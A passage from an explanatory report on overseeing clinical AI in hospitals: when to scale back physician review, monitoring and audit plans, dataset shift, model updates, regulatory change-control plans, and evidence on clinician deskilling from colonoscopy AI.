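Review can make care less accurate. In Google's study, physicians' edits worsened g-AMIE's diagnoses more often than they improved them. Once a system is good enough, a reviewer can add more errors than they remove, as the arithmetic given earlier shows. Review can also delay treatment and takes up physicians' time. A patient whose blood pressure tablets run out on a Friday may go without them until a doctor signs the renewal on Monday. A physician who spends the morning approving routine renewals has less time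 for patients who need an examination. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas.

Full review is most valuable for catching errors that are too rare to appear in a trial. If a system makes one life-threatening mistake in every 5,000 recommendations, a pilot with 1,000 cases has about an 82% chance of containing none. The hospital would need 15,000 cases without such a mistake to rule out a rate that high. At 10,000 recommendations a year, the system would make about two of these mistakes, and a reviewer who catches 60% would prevent about one. The same reviewer might also make 290 prescriptions slightly worse. Review would then lower average accuracy, but most patients would probably still prefer to keep it.

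Software faults add to this risk because they can affect many patients at once. A physician who prescribes the wrong dose usually harms one person before someone notices, but if an update makes the software misread kidney results, every patient with kidney disease may get the wrong dose that day. A clinician who reviews every recommendation could notice the pattern within hours, while one who reviews a monthly sample might miss it for weeks.

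Hospitals can keep full review for patients in whom a rare error could be fatal, such as those who take blood thinners, are pregnant or have kidney disease, and review a sample of the rest. They should define these groups by facts that staff can check rather than by the AI's confidence, which in AMIE's case did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Fixed checks, such as a required question about allergies before any antibiotic order, can also replace part of the reviewer's work.

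Any permission to review less should cover a named version of the software, a list of conditions and a limited period. Utah's agreements last for 12 months, and the state must then decide whether to extend them. A hospital could do the same, with full review returning automatically unless the committee sees new evidence and votes to renew the permission.

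## Watching performance after review is reduced

When clinicians stop checking every recommendation, a hospital loses its main source of information about the system's errors. It has to replace that information with automatic checks, audits and patient follow-up. It also needs clinicians who can take over at short notice, but some evidence suggests that doctors get worse at a task while software helps them with it.

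### A monitoring plan

Suppose a group of clinics uses the sore throat software for 5,000 patients a month, and most of its recommendations now take effect without a doctor's approval. The clinics could adopt a plan like this one, with limits based on their own pilot:

| Measure | How often | Cases | When to restore full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible inputs, such as a temperature of 98°C | Daily | All | Twice the usual share for two days |
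| Share of patients for whom the software recommends an antibiotic | Daily | All | Outside the pilot's range for two days |
| Wrong recommendations, as judged by independent clinicians | Monthly | 500 at random and 100 from high-risk groups | 11 errors in the random sample, or 8 in the other |
| Return visits and hospital admissions within 14 days | Weekly | All | One case of serious harm that the software probably caused |
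| Error rates by age, language and clinic | Every three months | All audited cases | For any group whose rate is clearly above the rest |

The daily checks need no medical judgement and reveal sudden faults fastest. The Toronto kidney model flagged every scan in its first silent trial, which anyone counting its positive results would have noticed within days. But only the audit can detect software that recommends antibiotics as often as before but for the wrong patients.

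*Monitor for value*, a guide from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), also recommends daily input checks and alerts when performance crosses a set limit. It calls for a named steward for each model and an agreed sequence of responses: pause the model, recalibrate it, and retire it if that fails. AHRQ advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI-related safety event and to give frontline staff a way to report one, because existing incident systems may have no category for such events.

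The steward, or a deputy on call, should be able to switch the system off for everyone at any hour without asking the supplier or a committee. Restarting it should require a committee's decision. Pausing too late can injure patients, which is worse than the extra work an unnecessary pause creates. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74% of US hospitals using predictive AI held more than one group or person accountable for evaluating it. Shared accountability can work for evaluation, but in an emergency staff need to know whom to call.

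Restoring full review also takes physicians' time: about 147 hours a month for 5,000 recommendations at 106 seconds each, which is nearly a full-time job. If the reviewing physicians have moved to other work, the clinics will have to send patients to ordinary appointments or close the service until someone is free. The clinics should choose between these options in advance and record the choice in the plan.

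### How soon an audit finds a problem

If the clinics audit 2% of their 5,000 monthly cases and 1% of recommendations are wrong, each audit of 100 cases will contain about one error. If the error rate doubles, each audit will contain about two. Nobody could detect the change from one month's results, because an audit at the old rate will often find two errors by chance.

The clinics could restore full review whenever they find three errors in a month, but they would have a false alarm about once a year. If they wait for four errors in a month, false alarms become rare, but the clinics will take seven months on average to react to a doubling of the error rate. By then the software will have made about 350 more wrong recommendations than it would have at the old rate.

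| Monthly audit | Errors expected at the old rate | Errors that restore full review | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubling | Extra wrong recommendations by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 1 | 4 | 4.5 years | 7 months | 350 |
| 500 at random | 5 | 11 | 6 years | 2.4 months | 120 |
| 1,000 at random | 10 | 18 | 6 years | 1.4 months | 70 |
| 100 from high-risk groups | 3 | 8 | 8 years | 4 months | 200 |

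The last row assumes an error rate of 3% for a fifth of patients, such as those with several illnesses, and 0.5% for the rest. Auditing only the high-risk patients cuts the delay from seven months to four with the same amount of work. But it would miss a fault that affects only healthy young adults, so the clinics also need to audit a random sample.

Larger audits use up much of the time that reduced review was meant to save. At five minutes a case, auditing 500 cases a month takes about 42 hours and auditing 1,000 takes about 83, more than half the time full review would need. The clinics could save some of this time by concentrating audits in periods when a fault is most likely, such as the two weeks after a software update or the opening of a new site.

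If the error rate rose to 10%, even the smallest audit, of 100 cases a month, would almost certainly find at least four errors in the first month. Audits can more easily miss rare, serious errors. If a year of monthly 500-case audits found none, the rate could still be as high as one in 2,000 by the 3/*n* rule, or 30 a year at these clinics. The plan therefore also includes following up return visits and admissions for every patient.

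### Why accuracy changes

A hospital's patients can change within weeks. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients and the model was raising spurious alerts. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the weeks before and after 24 US hospitals cancelled routine surgery. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since the remaining patients were sicker and COVID-19 can cause sepsis. Staff therefore needed to investigate the rise before concluding that the model was wrong.

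A change in record software can reduce a model's accuracy more than a change in patients. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor and colleagues (2019) trained research models on a Boston hospital's older intensive care records and tested them on later ones. After the hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008, one model's AUC for predicting death fell by 0.29. The new system stored the same kinds of measurement under different labels. When the researchers grouped the labels by clinical meaning, the fall shrank to 0.06. A hospital should therefore retest every model when it replaces its record system.

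Better care can also make a model inaccurate. The logistic EuroSCORE, an older statistical formula, estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. Hickey and colleagues (2013) found that these deaths fell in Britain and Ireland over a decade even though patients' average score rose. By 2011 the formula predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred. A new guideline can also make unchanged software outdated overnight, for example by recommending a shorter course of antibiotics.

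The supplier of a language model product can replace the model without changing what users see on the screen. The best-known measurement of such a change is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. That result has no direct bearing on medicine, but a clinic using the product would have seen the same name throughout. A hospital can also make such a change itself, as the Boston researchers testing AMIE did halfway through their study.

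### When treatment changes the score

A correct warning can be counted as false when treatment prevents the illness it predicted. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff treat all 100, and 25 of the 40 never develop it. The record shows 15 correct alerts instead of 40, so the alert's positive predictive value appears to have dropped from 40% to 15%. A hospital that relied on this figure might switch off an alert that had prevented 25 cases.

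Retraining on the same records makes the problem worse. Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this with data from about 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. With sensitivity held at 90%, models retrained after a period of use lost between 9 and 39 percentage points of specificity. The loss depended on how often staff acted on the predictions and how well the treatment worked, both of which the researchers had to assume.

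For treatment advice, the clinics can avoid much of this by having the audit panel judge each recommendation on what was knowable at the time, rather than on how the patient did. A risk score is harder to judge, because nobody can say whether a treated patient would otherwise have become ill. A hospital could withhold the alert for a small random group of patients and compare outcomes, but few ethics committees would accept this once staff believe that the alert saves lives. The hospital should at least record which patients were treated because of an alert, and exclude them when it retrains the model.

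### What a model update should trigger

DiMe describes retraining as "the creation of a new clinical tool" and recommends repeating the validation, often with the original tests. It also advises keeping a register of every version, with its training data, test results and dates of use. If a fault is found later, the hospital can use the register to identify which patients the faulty version assessed.

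The clinics can shorten the work by running the old and new versions on the same 1,000 recent cases. Suppose the two versions disagree in 60 cases, and a panel that doesn't know which version produced which answer finds the new one better in 30, worse in 12 and no different in 18. The update then prevents a net 18 errors per 1,000 cases, and the panel has scored only 60. The panel should still look closely at the 12 cases where the new version did worse. If most involve pregnant women, the clinics could accept the update but send pregnant patients to a doctor.

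With a language model, they should also run the old version twice. If its two runs give different answers in 40 of the 1,000 cases, much of the difference between the versions may be chance.

How much full review is needed after a change depends on what changed. For new wording on the screen, repeating a stored set of test cases may be enough. A different alert threshold or a retrained model requires the comparison above and a new period of full review. A different underlying model should also go through a silent trial, because it may make kinds of errors that clinicians never saw from the old one.

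In the United States, manufacturers can agree on future updates with the regulator before making them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers such agreements for AI in medical devices. A plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The company can then make the covered changes without a new application each time (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025), but other changes may still need one. For example, the maker of software that reads chest X-rays might agree with the FDA that it can retrain the software for a new brand of scanner, provided sensitivity stays above a stated level.

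This lets companies fix faults sooner, but an update that passes the manufacturer's tests can still perform worse at a particular hospital. The hospital should ask to see the plan before it buys, and the contract should guarantee notice of each update and the right to keep the old version until local testing is finished. Decision-support software that is exempt from FDA regulation doesn't need such a plan, so the contract may be the hospital's only protection for those products.

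### Whether clinicians keep their skills

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

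| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. If the loss is real, it also casts doubt on trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI. Detection with AI was no better than before the software was introduced, even though comparing the last two rows makes the software look helpful.

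The study has serious weaknesses. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may therefore have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. About two-thirds of the shortfall came from five of the 19 doctors, and the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall. Budzyń and two co-authors later called the work "hypothesis-generating".

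Two other studies did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, which could be due to chance. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a three-year study at a hospital in Yokohama, also found no decline in detection in examinations without AI.

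These results are reassuring but not conclusive. The plausible range for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also measured skill after the doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both studies are consistent with doctors concentrating less while they expect help and recovering once they know it has gone. In Yokohama, three more years of experience could have hidden a decline.

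Trainees may be at greater risk because they might never learn to work without AI. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, quotes an editorial that describes AI as a possible crutch that could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the trainee has to work without it. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five trials, the priority for research is how trainees later perform without AI.

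A hospital that reviews a sample relies on clinicians to take over when the software fails. Suppose clinicians caught 60% of its errors during the pilot but would catch only 40% after two years of seeing few cases. If the software's error rate rises to 2% and the clinics restore full review, 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations each month will reach patients, compared with 40 at the pilot's catch rate. The colonoscopy doctors at least kept performing the whole examination, while a physician who has stopped seeing patients with sore throats gets no such practice.

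In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of clinicians' performance with and without it. They argue that doctors can reasonably let some skills go if AI does that part of the job reliably, as long as the hospital preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. The clinics could combine this unaided work with their monthly audit. If 20 clinicians share the 500 random cases, each assesses 25 patients a month without seeing the software's answer. This keeps the clinicians in practice and gives the clinics independent judgements to score the software against.

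### How many hospitals test their AI

Chang and colleagues used a 2024 survey of US hospitals. Among those with predictive AI:

| Type of check | At least some models | Most or all models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

A fifth of respondents didn't know whether anyone had tested for bias, which is worrying because the respondent was usually the person who knew most about the hospital's computer systems. Only about half of hospitals responded, and those that test their models may have been more willing to do so. The survey also didn't measure how good the tests were, so a hospital that looked at 50 cases once could give the same answer as one that audits 500 a month.

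Reports of the previous year's survey give very different figures. According to MedTech Dive, 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that under half had tested them for bias. Chang and colleagues give 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias in the same year. The lower figures probably count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models, since Chang and colleagues' figures by that measure are 63% and 44%.

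Hospitals have since adopted AI faster than researchers have measured how they test it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier, and that 54% used some form of AI for clinical decision support. The study did not cover testing. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend tests on local data and regular bias audits, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). The Joint Commission now also offers hospitals a voluntary certificate in responsible AI use, which does not cover individual products, Fierce Healthcare reports.

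### Systems that hospitals gave up

There are few published cases like Michigan's, where the hospital switched off its sepsis alert because its patients had changed. Other hospitals have dropped AI because it didn't help enough. Zhou describes a three-month trial of colonoscopy software at Stanford, where doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the software and 41.8% without it. The unit reasonably decided not to keep the software, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Calafiore reports that when 42 US veterans' facilities introduced the same product, detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while it fell slightly at 97 facilities without the product.

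MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend cancer treatments, but let IBM's contract expire in 2016 without putting the system into routine use. University of Texas auditors examined the spending and contracts, not the quality of the advice. They noted that the pilot system did not work with the hospital's new electronic records, so MD Anderson would have had to rebuild the connection and test the system again before any doctor could rely on it.
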